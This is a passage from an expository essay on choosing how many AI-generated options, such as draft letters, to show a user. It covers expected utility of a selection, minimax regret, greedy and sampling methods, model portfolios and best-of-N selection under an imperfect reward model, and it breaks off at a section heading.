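Mathematicians call this property submodularity. A function of sets is submodular if adding an item to a set always raises its value by at least as much as adding the same item to a larger set that contains every item in the smaller one. EUS with an error-free chooser is submodular. Under any one utility function u, adding a new option x to menu S raises the menu's value by u(x) − max u(S) if that difference is positive, and by nothing otherwise, where max u(S) is the highest utility already on the menu. Adding other options to S first can never lower max u(S), so it can never increase the gain from x. This holds under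 every utility function, so it also holds for the average over the posterior.

*Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on picking a group of experts, proves that adding members has diminishing returns in a simpler case, where each expert either solves a task or fails. The group succeeds if at least one member does. A new member therefore helps only on tasks that everyone else fails, and a larger group leaves fewer of those. The same is true of a menu if each letter is either acceptable or not. Diminishing returns of this kind, called submodularity, also let a system build a nearly optimal menu by adding one option at a time.

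The property concerns adding an option to a fixed menu. If the system chooses the whole menu afresh at each size, the gains need not shrink with each added option. Suppose there are three equally common tastes. Each has a specialist draft worth 1 to people with that taste and 0 to everyone else, and there is also a general draft worth 0.4 to everyone. The best single output is the general draft, the best pair is any two specialists, worth 0.67 on average, and the best menu of three is all the specialists, worth 1.0. The second option therefore adds 0.27 and the third adds 0.33. A designer who tried menus of two and found a modest improvement could wrongly conclude that a third option would add even less.

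### Menus without probabilities

Computing EUS requires probabilities, which come from a prior and a model of how people answer. A designer may not trust either when there are few answers and the stakes are high. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, consider how a housing agency in Los Angeles should choose a policy for allocating homes. More than 66,000 people there are homeless on any given night, and 22,769 housing units became available over a year. Their method asks the decision-maker a moderate number of pairwise questions and keeps a set of possible utility functions without assigning them probabilities. It then recommends the policy that does best in the worst case.

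Viappiani and Boutilier apply the worst-case approach to menus. The setwise maximum regret of a menu is

SMR(S) = max over u of [ max u(pool) − max u(S) ]

where max u(pool) is the utility of the best output available and max u(S) is that of the best one on the menu. The system picks the menu that makes this number smallest, a rule called setwise minimax regret. We can think of it as a game with three moves. The system commits to a menu, an adversary picks the utility function that makes the menu look worst, and the chooser then takes the best option for that utility function.

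Offering C alone has a maximum regret of 0.4, because she could have had a draft worth 1. Adding D doesn't change this. A and B each have a maximum regret of 1 when offered alone, but offering both reduces it to 0, because one of them is the best draft whichever account is right.

Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with a range of possible utilities. Five items have two features each. An item's utility is w times its first feature plus (1 − w) times its second, where the weight w can be anything from 0 to 1.

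| Item | First feature | Second feature | Maximum regret if offered alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

Item 5 is the safest single choice, although it is not the best item for any value of w. But every pair that includes it has a maximum regret of at least 0.45, while items 1 and 4 together have a maximum regret of 0.07. That maximum occurs at w = 0, where item 3 is worth 0.75 and item 1 is worth 0.68. The best menu of three (items 1, 3 and 4) lowers the maximum regret to 0.047, and the best menu of four, which leaves out item 5, lowers it to 0.

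With the same items, a top-k list can also do nearly as well as the best pair. If every value of w is equally likely, items 2 and 1 have the highest expected utilities, 0.55 and 0.515. Together they have an EUS of 0.66, compared with 0.67 for the best pair, which is again items 1 and 4. The list does well because its two items happen to favour different features.

Vayanos and colleagues consider two worst-case rules, one that minimises the largest regret and one that maximises the lowest utility. Minimising regret is safer for a reward learned from comparisons, because the zero point of such a reward is arbitrary. Regret is a difference between two utilities on the same account, so the zero point cancels out. Under the second rule, shifting one account's zero point can change which menu has the highest minimum utility.

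The worst-case approach has its own drawbacks. It counts a utility function as much as any other even if a posterior would give it a probability of one in a thousand, so a menu may include an option for a taste that hardly anyone has. Errors in the comparisons are also hard to handle. If a system removes every utility function that conflicts with an answer, one careless answer can remove the true one. Viappiani and Boutilier call the difficulty with noisy answers the main limitation of minimax regret. Vayanos and colleagues address it by allowing a limited amount of error in the answers before ruling out a utility function.

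### Where the idea comes from

Viappiani and Boutilier trace the formula for an error-free chooser to a 2005 paper on recommendation sets by Price and Messinger, who observed that listing the items with the highest expected utilities does not generally give a good set. Viappiani and Boutilier published a version based on worst-case regret in 2009. Their *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010) extends the Bayesian version to choosers who make errors, and proves that the best menu is also the best question to ask when the chooser makes no errors. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011) presents the Bayesian and worst-case versions together, and their 2020 article contains the full proofs.

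Economists had reached the same formula much earlier while studying why people like to keep their options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a menu now and will pick one item from it later. Someone certain of their tastes should value a menu exactly as much as its best item, so combining two menus would be no better than having the better of the two. But people often prefer the combined menu to either one. In an example from Ahn and Sarver, someone booking a restaurant may want both steak and salad on the menu because they don't know which they will want at dinner.

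Kreps asks what could explain a person's preferences between menus. He assumes that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, and allows a combined menu to be strictly better than each of its parts. Under a further condition on how these preferences fit together, he proves that the person chooses between menus as if they were uncertain about their future tastes and valued each menu by adding up the utility of its best item under each possible taste. This sum is EUS with the probabilities absorbed into the utilities.

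In Kreps's account the person is unsure of her own future tastes, while in the letters example the system is unsure of her present ones. The formula is the same because in both cases someone fixes the menu before the relevant taste is known, and someone who knows it makes the final choice. Both kinds of uncertainty can occur together. If the woman can't yet tell whether she will feel warm or brisk towards her brother when she sends the letter, more comparisons today would not remove the reason to show her both drafts.

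Under Kreps's theorem, different lists of possible tastes can explain the same preferences between menus. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) removes most of this ambiguity by expanding the set of things the person chooses between. Even then, menu preferences alone can't distinguish a likely taste with mild preferences from an unlikely taste with strong ones, because only the product of probability and utility enters the sum. Ahn and Sarver separate the two by also using data on what people later pick from their menus.

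### What the result assumes

EUS is calculated under the posterior, so it is accurate only if the posterior includes the person's true taste. Suppose that, with probability q, the woman has a taste that neither account describes, under which A and B are both worth 0 and C is still worth 0.6. The menu of A and B is then worth 1 − q, which is less than the menu of A and C if q is above 25%, and less than C alone if q is above 40%. A system whose posterior gives this taste no probability will still value the menu of A and B at 1.0. The system could protect her by adding C as a third option, since an accurate chooser with C on her menu never does worse than C. People can make the same mistake about themselves. Ahn and Sarver characterise the case in which a person choosing a menu completely overlooks a taste that she turns out to have when she picks from it.

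The result also assumes that the chooser picks accurately. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that no menu is worth more to a chooser who makes errors than to one who makes none. An extra option can reduce a menu's value, but only if the chooser makes errors. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) finds that the best number of options is finite for a person who makes such errors. Some people may want a smaller menu because they expect to choose badly from a larger one. Dekel and colleagues allow for this by letting a person sometimes prefer to commit in advance. The woman might ask not to see an angry draft because she knows she would be tempted to send it.

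Finally, EUS ignores the effort of looking at the options, but reading ten letters takes time. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) subtracts a search cost from the utility of the best item on the menu. The search cost is proportional to the logarithm of the number of items, so going from two items to four increases it as much as going from four to eight. The paper also subtracts a term for the user's effort in describing what she wants, since a more precise description can take the place of a longer menu. With these subtractions, a menu can be worth less than a single output even if the chooser never makes a mistake. Showing A and B in place of C raises the woman's expected utility by 0.4 before effort is counted, so the menu is worth showing only if the effort of comparing the two letters lowers her utility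 by less than that.

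## Choosing which options to show, and how many

A pool of 100 drafts gives about 75 million possible menus of five. Computing the EUS of every menu would take far too long for a single letter, so systems use shortcuts. The example with four letters is small enough to show where each shortcut fails.

### Greedy selection

Greedy selection starts with the draft that has the highest expected utility, then keeps adding whichever draft raises EUS the most until the menu is full. To pick five drafts from 100, it evaluates 490 possible additions. Each evaluation takes little compute, because the system only has to store the highest utility among the drafts already chosen, under each utility function sampled from the posterior.

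In the letters example, the two accounts of the woman's taste are equally likely. Greedy selection first picks C, the compromise, which has an expected utility of 0.6. Adding D, the clumsier compromise, would leave EUS at 0.6, while adding A (warm) or B (plain) raises it to 0.8. Greedy selection therefore ends with a pair worth 0.8, although A and B together are worth 1.0. It misses that pair because it starts with C, the best single draft, and never removes a draft. With a third slot, it would add whichever of A and B was missing and reach 1.0.

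When the chooser makes no errors, submodularity limits how far greedy selection can fall short of the best menu. Suppose the best menu of k drafts is worth G more than the current menu. Adding all k of those drafts to the current menu would gain at least G. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each one separately sum to at least G, so at least one draft would gain G/k or more. Each greedy step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains. This fraction rises toward 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows, so greedy selection always gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best menu's EUS. For a menu of two the minimum is 75%, and in the letters example greedy selection gets 80%.

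These percentages assume that utilities are never negative and that an empty menu is worth 0, but comparisons don't determine where zero lies. Adding 10 to every utility would turn the 80% into 98% without improving the menu. The gain over the single best output is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the zero point. Greedy selection picks that output first, which leaves k − 1 steps to increase the gain. By the same argument, it gets at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ⁻¹ of the largest possible gain. For two drafts this is 50%, which matches the letters example, where the gain is 0.2 out of a possible 0.4.

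### Query iteration

Viappiani and Boutilier's query iteration starts from a full menu and improves it. For each draft on the menu, the system finds the utility functions under which the chooser would pick it. It then replaces that draft with whichever draft has the highest expected utility across those functions, and repeats this until the menu stops changing.

Suppose it starts from the greedy menu of A and C. If the woman values warmth, she picks A, and no draft suits her better, so A stays. If she values plainness, she picks C, but B would suit her better, so B replaces C. The new menu is worth 1.0, and another round leaves it unchanged.

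EUS can't fall from one round to the next if the chooser is accurate. In the cases where she would have picked a given old draft, the new draft that replaces it is at least as good on average. She switches to another draft on the new menu only if it is better for her.

The process can still get stuck. If the menu is C and D, she always picks C, which stays because it is the best draft on average. She never picks D, so there are no cases to use in choosing its replacement, and the menu remains at 0.6 unless the system swaps D for something else. Starting from several different menus and keeping the best result makes this less likely.

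Query iteration finds each replacement through an ordinary search for the one best output under an averaged reward, so it is useful when the system hasn't yet written the drafts. For each option, the system can average the reward over the cases in which the person would pick that option, then have a language model write a new draft that scores well under that average.

### Sampling from the posterior

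A simpler method is to draw a utility function at random from the posterior, show the output with the highest utility under it, and repeat this k times. With the letters, each draw gives A or B with equal probability. Half the time, two draws give both A and B, for an EUS of 1.0. Otherwise they give two copies of the same letter, for an EUS of 0.5. The average is 0.75, slightly worse than greedy selection. If the system redraws whenever it gets a duplicate, it always shows A and B. It never shows C, because C doesn't have the highest utility under either account.

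Dong and colleagues treat posterior sampling as a simplified description of what a generative model does by default when asked for several suggestions. In their model, a taste and a product are each a direction in a space of d features. A product's utility is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's taste, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an unrelated product. Every taste is equally common. The user describes her taste in a noisy message, whose typical alignment with her true taste is ρ. The system then draws k products independently, and she always picks the best one.

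Posterior sampling works poorly here when the menu is short. A single sampled product has an alignment of about ρ with the message, and the message has an alignment of about ρ with her taste, so the product's utility is about ρ². Recommending exactly what the message describes would give ρ. If ρ is 0.6, the sampled product's utility is about 0.36 instead of 0.6. The sampled product includes random guesses about everything she left out, and with only one product she can't reject the bad ones.

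Dong and colleagues therefore also consider a tilted distribution, in which the system gives the message a fixed weight v in every option and varies only the rest at random. With many features, the best weight is

v = ρ / √(1 − (1 − ρ²)e^(−2α)), where α = (ln k)/d

With one option, v is 1 and the system follows the message exactly. As the menu grows, v falls towards ρ, the typical weight under posterior sampling. For ρ = 0.6 and d = 15, their formulas give roughly these utilities for the option she picks:

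| Options shown | Posterior sampling | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The formulas are limits for large d, so the figures are only approximate at 15 features. Still, the gap between the columns shrinks quickly as the number of options grows. A system that shows two or three drafts should keep them close to the request, while one that shows fifteen can let them vary more.

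### Different utilities with the same favourite

Different utility functions can have the same favourite, so choosing utility functions that are far apart and showing the favourite of each can produce duplicates. Suppose a person gives warmth a weight of w and plainness a weight of 1 − w, so that letter A is worth w, letter B is worth 1 − w, and letter C is worth 0.6 whatever w is. A is the favourite for every w above 0.6, so a system that chose 0.65, 0.8 and 1 as values of w would show A three times.

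A small change in the weights can also change a person's favourite, even when they would lose little by getting the old one. The favourite is C at w = 0.58 and A at w = 0.62, but someone at 0.62 who gets C loses only 0.02. The distance between two utility functions is therefore a poor guide to whether a menu needs an option for each. That depends on how much a person with one utility function would lose by taking the other's favourite.

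Comparing the outputs avoids the duplicates, though it depends on how the system measures their differences. Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, let an engineer choose which expensive experiment to run next. A Gaussian process predicts the results of possible experiments and gives each one a score, such as its expected improvement on the best result so far. The method has four steps:

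1. Find the experiment with the highest score and put it on the menu.
2. Search for sets of alternatives that trade their total score against the variety of the whole menu.
3. Pick the set at the "knee" of this trade-off, where further variety starts to cost much more in score.
4. Let the engineer choose one experiment, run it and update the model.

Variety here is the determinant of the matrix of Gaussian process covariances between every pair of options. For two options with variance 1 and correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r², which is 0 for duplicates, 0.19 for a correlation of 0.9 and 1 for unrelated options. If variety were not considered, the alternatives would all be copies of the top-scoring experiment. That experiment is always included because, if the score has a single sharp peak, a search for variety might otherwise place options on either side of the peak and miss it.

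These covariances come from the distances between designs. With letters, this would mean rewarding differences in the text whether or not they affected utility. If the method used the posterior covariance of the utilities instead, the determinant would treat options that succeed in opposite cases like duplicates. The utilities of A and B have a correlation of −1, so r² is 1 and the determinant is 0. Because there are only two accounts of her taste, the determinant is 0 for every pair of the four letters, so the method couldn't distinguish the best pair from the worst.

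One advantage of using distance between designs over EUS is that it can put options on the menu that differ in ways that are unimportant under the posterior but that an expert may know matter.

Six postgraduate chemical engineers tested the method on two simulated design problems, a coiled reactor and a process that grows cyanobacteria. On average, they found better designs than 32 automatic runs did. But they could also suggest up to eight starting designs, and in the cyanobacteria problem much of the improvement came from these, so the menus don't explain all of it. One participant wanted a way to reject every option. Another picked an experiment he expected to fail, so that the system would stop proposing it. The model learns only from experiments that someone runs, so an option the engineer passes over can return in the next round.

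### A small portfolio of models

The same problem arises when a developer has to decide which language models to offer. Suppose there are separate reward functions for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and users weight them differently. Training a model for every possible weighting is impossible. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, present PALM, an algorithm that builds a small portfolio containing a nearly optimal model for every weighting. Formally, for any list of weights w there must be a model π in the portfolio with

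J(π, w) ≥ (1 − ε) · J*(w) − δ

where J is the model's average weighted reward, less an optional penalty for moving far from a reference model, and J* is the highest value that any available model reaches. The tolerances ε and δ set how large the shortfall may be.

PALM first lays a grid over the possible weights. It spaces the points by a constant ratio, except close to zero, where that would require too many points and it uses a fixed distance instead. An evenly spaced grid would represent small weights poorly. With a spacing of 0.1, for example, it could round weights of 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.9 and 0.1, doubling the second weight.

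It then goes through the grid and trains a model only where it can't show that an existing one is good enough. J* is convex in the weights, so the best value at a point between two others can't lie above the straight line joining their best values. For this check, that line gives an upper bound without any training.

Suppose w is again the weight on warmth, and PALM has trained one model at w = 1, which writes letters like A and scores 1, and another at w = 0, which writes letters like B and also scores 1. At w = 0.5 the upper bound is 1, but both models score only 0.5, so PALM trains a third model, which writes letters like C and scores 0.6. At w = 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, the upper bound is now 0.8. The first model scores 0.75 there, so if the tolerance is 10%, PALM can skip this point.

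Finally, PALM prunes the portfolio. It repeatedly keeps the model that covers the most uncovered grid points and discards the models it doesn't need.

Kim and colleagues prove that with d rewards the portfolio has at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/a))^(d−1)

models, where μ and a control the relative and absolute tolerances. Smaller values give a better approximation but allow a larger portfolio. The relative shortfall ε is at most 2μ, and δ also shrinks as μ and a do. The bound doesn't depend on the number of users, but it is very loose. For μ = 0.1 and a = 0.01, it allows 556 models with two rewards and about 86 million with four.

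The portfolios in their experiments were much smaller. They compared PALM with portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced weights and from random weights. For the largest portfolio in each task, the worst relative shortfall on a set of test weights was:

| Task | Rewards | Models kept | PALM | Even spacing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 2 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
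| Safety | 2 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53% |
| Assistant | 3 | 6 | 0.00% | 1.0% | 26% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41% |

PALM did not do best in every comparison. With two models on the safety task, its worst absolute shortfall was 0.053, against 0.029 for even spacing. It also trains more models than it keeps. On HelpSteer it trained 11 or 12 to obtain five, while the other methods trained only five, but this was still far fewer than training one for each of the 14,911 grid points. When Kim and colleagues applied the same search and pruning steps to an evenly spaced grid, with a similar amount of training, PALM usually still did better.

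One of their examples shows how evenly spaced weights can waste one of the options shown. They asked models on the safety task whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The model with equal weights on the two rewards and the model with all its weight on the second reward gave almost the same answer, saying that it is not wrong. PALM's third model, with weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, answered that it is generally wrong.

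Kim and colleagues suggest that a provider could offer such a portfolio as a menu of presets to users who can't state their weights. The guarantee resembles setwise minimax regret, since it limits the worst loss over all weightings without using probabilities. But it applies to the average reward over many requests, so two models that differ on average could still write the same letter to the woman's brother. A relative shortfall also depends on where each reward's zero is set, which is a convention. The guarantee does not cover errors that all the supplied rewards share.

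### How many options to show

The gain from another option has to exceed the effort of looking at it. To decide how many options to show, a system should find a good menu of each size and then compare the sizes. Greedy selection that stops when the next draft isn't worth reading can miss a better menu. Suppose the effort of reading each extra letter subtracts 0.25 from a menu's value to the woman. Greedy selection starts with C, which is worth 0.6, and stops there because a second letter would add only 0.2. The menu of A and B is worth 1.0, or 0.75 after subtracting the effort of reading one extra letter.

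Dong and colleagues ask how long the menu should be when the user can also put effort into describing her taste more precisely. Besides the logarithmic search penalty, they subtract a communication penalty proportional to the information in her message, measured by how far the message moves the posterior from the prior.

Under the tilted distribution, their formulas simplify in a way that makes the trade-off easy to see. Let β be the information in the message divided by the number of features, just as α is ln k divided by the number of features. With the best weight v, the utility of the option she picks is then

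√(1 − e^(−2(α + β)))

Only the sum of α and β matters. Doubling the menu increases the sum by one bit, as much as a reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A menu of four therefore adds as much as two such answers. Since a longer menu and more information about her taste are interchangeable, the user should rely entirely on whichever takes less effort per bit. If that is describing her taste, she should describe it carefully and get one output; otherwise, she should say nothing and look through a long menu.

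Posterior sampling usually leads to a mixture of describing and looking instead. It makes poor use of the message when the menu is short, so some extra options are worthwhile even if describing takes little effort. It also makes describing less rewarding, so users should stop describing at a lower level of effort than they would under the tilted distribution. In the limit of many features, a single output is never best unless describing takes no effort or looking is impossibly hard. With a finite number of features, a single output can be best, because going from one option to two adds a fixed amount of effort that may outweigh the gain.

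The best menu size grows exponentially with the number of features, d, as k = e^(αd). Dong and colleagues give an example with d = 15 and α = 0.15 and report a menu of 15, but the formula gives e^2.25, or about 9.5 options. A menu of 15 would need an α of about 0.18.

The size is also very sensitive to the costs. When the user sends no message, the best exponent is

α = ½ ln(½ + √(¼ + 1/c²))

where c is d times the search-cost parameter. With 15 features, a menu of 15 is best when c is about 1.27. Doubling the search cost reduces the best menu to two or three. A designer who can only guess at the cost of reading a draft can't get a reliable menu size from this formula.

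The logarithmic search cost is doubtful for letters. It measures the information gained by learning which of k equally promising options is best, but the time needed to read k letters grows roughly in proportion to k. In the example with 15 options, the search cost of looking through all of them is about 0.23, and the one she picks is worth about 0.55. If each option after the first added as much to the search cost as the second does under the logarithmic rule, the 14 extra options would add about 0.82, more than the pick is worth. The best menu would therefore be much shorter.

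Dong and colleagues' examples are more useful than the numbers. Someone who asks for a long research report won't want to read several versions, so she should write a careful request and get one report. Someone browsing in a shop may not know what she wants, so she needs a wide selection. Most online shopping falls in between, where the shopper gives a rough description and gets a list.

They also divide the features into those that are easy to describe and those that are hard. The user should describe the easy ones, and the options on the menu should differ in the hard ones. The woman can easily say that the letter must be short and refuse the loan, but may find it hard to say how warm it should sound, so a good menu would contain short refusals that differ in warmth.

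Simulations can make long menus look better than they are. Savage and del Rio Chanona increased the number of options from three to six on a standard test problem, which generally made the search faster. But they fixed the simulated engineer's accuracy in advance. They acknowledge that a real person may find six options harder to compare than three, which their simulation leaves out.

### Showing more or asking more

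In the model of Dong and colleagues, the user decides how much to say, whereas in *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) the system decides how many questions to ask before it produces a single output. An output has n features with two possible values each, such as whether an email opens with a greeting. Users come in two types with opposite tastes, and each user differs from her type on any given feature with probability p. The system can ask about individual features but not about the type. The user's utility is the number of features the output gets right minus the number of questions asked.

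With ten features, p = 0.1 and two equally common types, the system gets five features right on average if it asks nothing. One answer identifies the person's type with 90% probability. The system is then certain to be right about the feature it asked about and has an 82% chance of being right about each of the other nine, for a utility of 7.4 after subtracting the penalty for asking. One question is best, because a second lowers the utility to 6.6. Two conflicting answers cancel out, so the second question makes the system no better at identifying her type.

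If 90% of users belong to one type, the system shouldn't ask any questions. Giving everyone the majority's output has an average utility of 8.2, and asking one question lowers it to 7.4. A single answer that points to the minority isn't enough to overcome the prior, so it wouldn't change the output. But the majority's output gets about one feature in ten right for someone in the minority, compared with nine for someone in the majority. Park and colleagues find that the smaller the minority, the less reason there is to ask a question that would help its members.

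Their model makes it easy to compare a menu with a question, though they don't consider menus. Suppose the system writes one email for each type and shows both. A user of either type picks the one that suits her and gets nine of the ten features right on average. When the types are equally common, this beats asking one question if reading the second email takes less effort than answering about 1.6 questions. The menu does better because her choice reflects all ten features, rather than a single one on which she might be untypical.

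When 90% of users belong to one type, the menu raises average utility from 8.2 to 9.0, so the system should show the second email only if the effort of reading it is worth less than 0.8 of a question. Nearly all of the gain goes to the minority, whose utility rises from 1 to 9 before the effort of reading is subtracted. The majority spends that effort on an email it doesn't need.

The best number of questions to ask therefore depends on how much weight the system gives to the people it serves worst. Park and colleagues tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked, subtracted 0.3 from utility for each question, and had the system guess the remaining answers. Four questions gave the highest average utility. With a strong aversion to inequality, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. In their theoretical model, however,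 an extreme aversion to inequality can make it best again to ask nothing, because the questions lower everyone's utility without removing the worst outcomes.

Both questions and descriptions assume that people can express what they want before they see an output. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, argue that people often discover requirements only when they see a concrete proposal. They studied a simplified school timetabling problem in San Francisco, with ten schools and three possible start times, which allows 59,049 timetables. Language models played parents, principals and other stakeholders, each with a hidden utility function. The system found a timetable with the highest possible utility in 65% of conversations but only 17% of single exchanges, even though the simulated stakeholder in a single exchange tried to give all the relevant information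 at the start.

The test measures the benefit of a whole conversation, in which the system both asks questions and shows proposals, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The simulated stakeholders also had fixed utilities from the start, so their difficulty was expressing what they wanted. A menu can help with that by letting the woman recognise a letter she couldn't have described.

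## Reward-model error with one output and with several

EUS takes the system's posterior as correct. Suppose instead that the system has a single learned reward, which is sometimes wrong, and that nobody knows where. It can return the output with the highest learned reward, or show the k highest and let the chooser pick. To compare these policies we need one measure of reward-model error. Most of the theory puts utility and learned reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses

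e_RM² = E[(learned reward − utility)²]

where E averages over the outputs a language model would ordinarily write for the request. If e_RM is 0.1, a typical output's score is off by about 0.1. A rare output can be off by much more, because it barely affects the average.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three letters all have a utility of 0, and each one's learned reward contains a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 because the system picks the letter with the most positive error. With 100 letters, the highest score averages 2.5. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that we should expect a chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that the expected disappointment shrinks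 as the options' true values move further apart.

Picking the highest-scoring letter can still be a good policy, even though the curse inflates its score. Suppose the utilities of the 100 letters also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The winning score then averages about 3.5. Half of that is error, so the winner's utility averages about 1.8, compared with 0 for a random letter and 2.5 for the best letter in the pool. If an accurate chooser picks from the five highest-scoring letters, the average utility is about 2.3, which is most of the way from 1.8 to 2.5.

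*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about the term, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards the average and pulls noisier estimates further. In the example with 100 letters, it would halve every score. The winning score would then be right on average, but the system would still return the same letter. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others.

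### Why a larger pool can make the output worse

Best-of-N sampling generates N outputs and returns the one with the highest learned reward. It can fail badly if the largest errors are among the highest scores. Suppose a language model can write only three letters for the woman:

| Letter | Share of samples | Learned reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 5% | 0.99 | 1 |
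| Flattering | 1% | 1 | 0 |

The learned reward is almost exactly right for 99% of samples, and e_RM is 0.1. With one sample, her expected utility is 0.52. With 20 samples, it rises to 0.67, because they often include the good letter and usually don't include the flattering one. With 100 samples, the chance that they include the flattering letter is 63%, and her expected utility falls to 0.37. With 500 samples, it is below 0.01.

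*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) gives an exact formula for the chance that best-of-N returns a right answer when every answer is either right or wrong. The formula uses the share of answers at each score that are right. The chance equals this share at the pool's highest score, averaged over the pools the model might generate. If the share never falls as the score rises, drawing more samples never lowers the chance. In a very large pool, the chance depends only on the share at the very top of the score range. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also analyses best-of-N with separate score distributions for right and wrong answers. Right answers can score higher on average even when a few wrong answers get the highest scores.

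Random mistakes by the scorer also do a lot of harm, even if they don't favour any particular kind of answer. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a language model answered 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 32 times each. At least one answer was right for 77.2% of the questions, so a perfect checker had a 77.2% success rate. Randomly flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts cut the success rate to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%. A checker that used only the answer's format scored 21.3%, about the same as a random pick.

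*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the share of questions for which the pool contains a right answer minus the share for which the system returns one. The gap above is 24 percentage points when 10% of verdicts are flipped. A menu can close some of this gap if a person recognises a right answer that the scorer missed.

### Returning one output more cautiously

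Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method can do if it must return one output. The answer depends on e_RM and on how readily the language model writes good outputs, which they measure with the coverage coefficient:

C* = E[ π*(y) / π(y) ]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes output y, π*(y) is the probability that an ideal policy returns it, and E averages over the ideal policy's outputs. If the ideal policy always returns one best output, C* is 1 divided by the probability that the model writes it. The model writes the good letter 5% of the time, so C* is 20.

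Huang and colleagues prove that every method has some case in which its regret is at least a quarter of √(C* e_RM²). With e_RM = 0.1 and C* = 20, that is 0.11. For best-of-N, leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bound on regret is

C*/N + √(N e_RM²)

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good output. The second term grows because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely as it is in a single sample, so the reward model's mean squared error on the returned output can reach N e_RM². With e_RM = 0.1 and N = 100, the bound allows a root-mean-square error of 1, which is the full range of the reward scale.

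Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N can have regret of order e_RM^(2/3), while the lowest possible regret is of order e_RM. For an e_RM of 0.001, these orders are 0.01 and 0.001. The disadvantage mostly disappears if there is a single best output, as in the three-letter example.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

1. Generate N outputs and use their learned rewards to compute a cutoff.
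2. Give each output above the cutoff a weight proportional to how far it exceeds the cutoff, and give the others no weight.
3. Go through the outputs in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

A parameter, β, limits how much the method can raise the probability of any output, however large the pool is. With a suitable β, regret stays of order √(C* e_RM²) as N grows, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. In the three-letter example, setting β to e_RM/√C* makes the method return the good letter 83% of the time and the flattering letter 17%, for an expected utility of 0.83, compared with at most 0.67 for best-of-N.

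Huang and colleagues tested both methods on pools of 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary answers:

| Task | Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MMLU (maths and chemistry) | GEMMA-RM | +7.6 | +14.3 |
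| MMLU (maths and chemistry) | ARMO-RM | +16.2 | +21.1 |
| MATH | GEMMA-RM | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| MATH | LLAMA-RM | +41.7 | +41.5 |

The cautious method helped most when the reward model was poor, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the cautious method because it used the best β found, while best-of-N used an untuned N.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead subtract a penalty from the learned reward of each unusual output. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical outputs, and use its prediction error as the penalty. Llama-3.2-3B, another small language model, generated the answers. On GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. With the penalty, it was 81.1% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks on which they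 had not trained the network, accuracy at 512 samples was 1.7% without the penalty and 11.0% with it. Choosing the answer with the smallest penalty and ignoring the learned reward gave 22.1%, so including the learned reward lowered accuracy on these tasks.

Selecting too cautiously loses some of the benefit of a good reward model. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found that InferenceTimePessimism tends to stop improving early as the pool grows, both on maths problems and on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended requests for which a separate reward model was used to measure utility. Their method checks how the highest learned rewards in each pool are spread. It picks cautiously if many outputs score close to the maximum and more like best-of-N if high scores are rare. It kept utility high with large pools, where best-of-N declined, but its estimate of the spread can be unreliable with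 fewer than 50 samples.

### Tuning how strongly to trust the score

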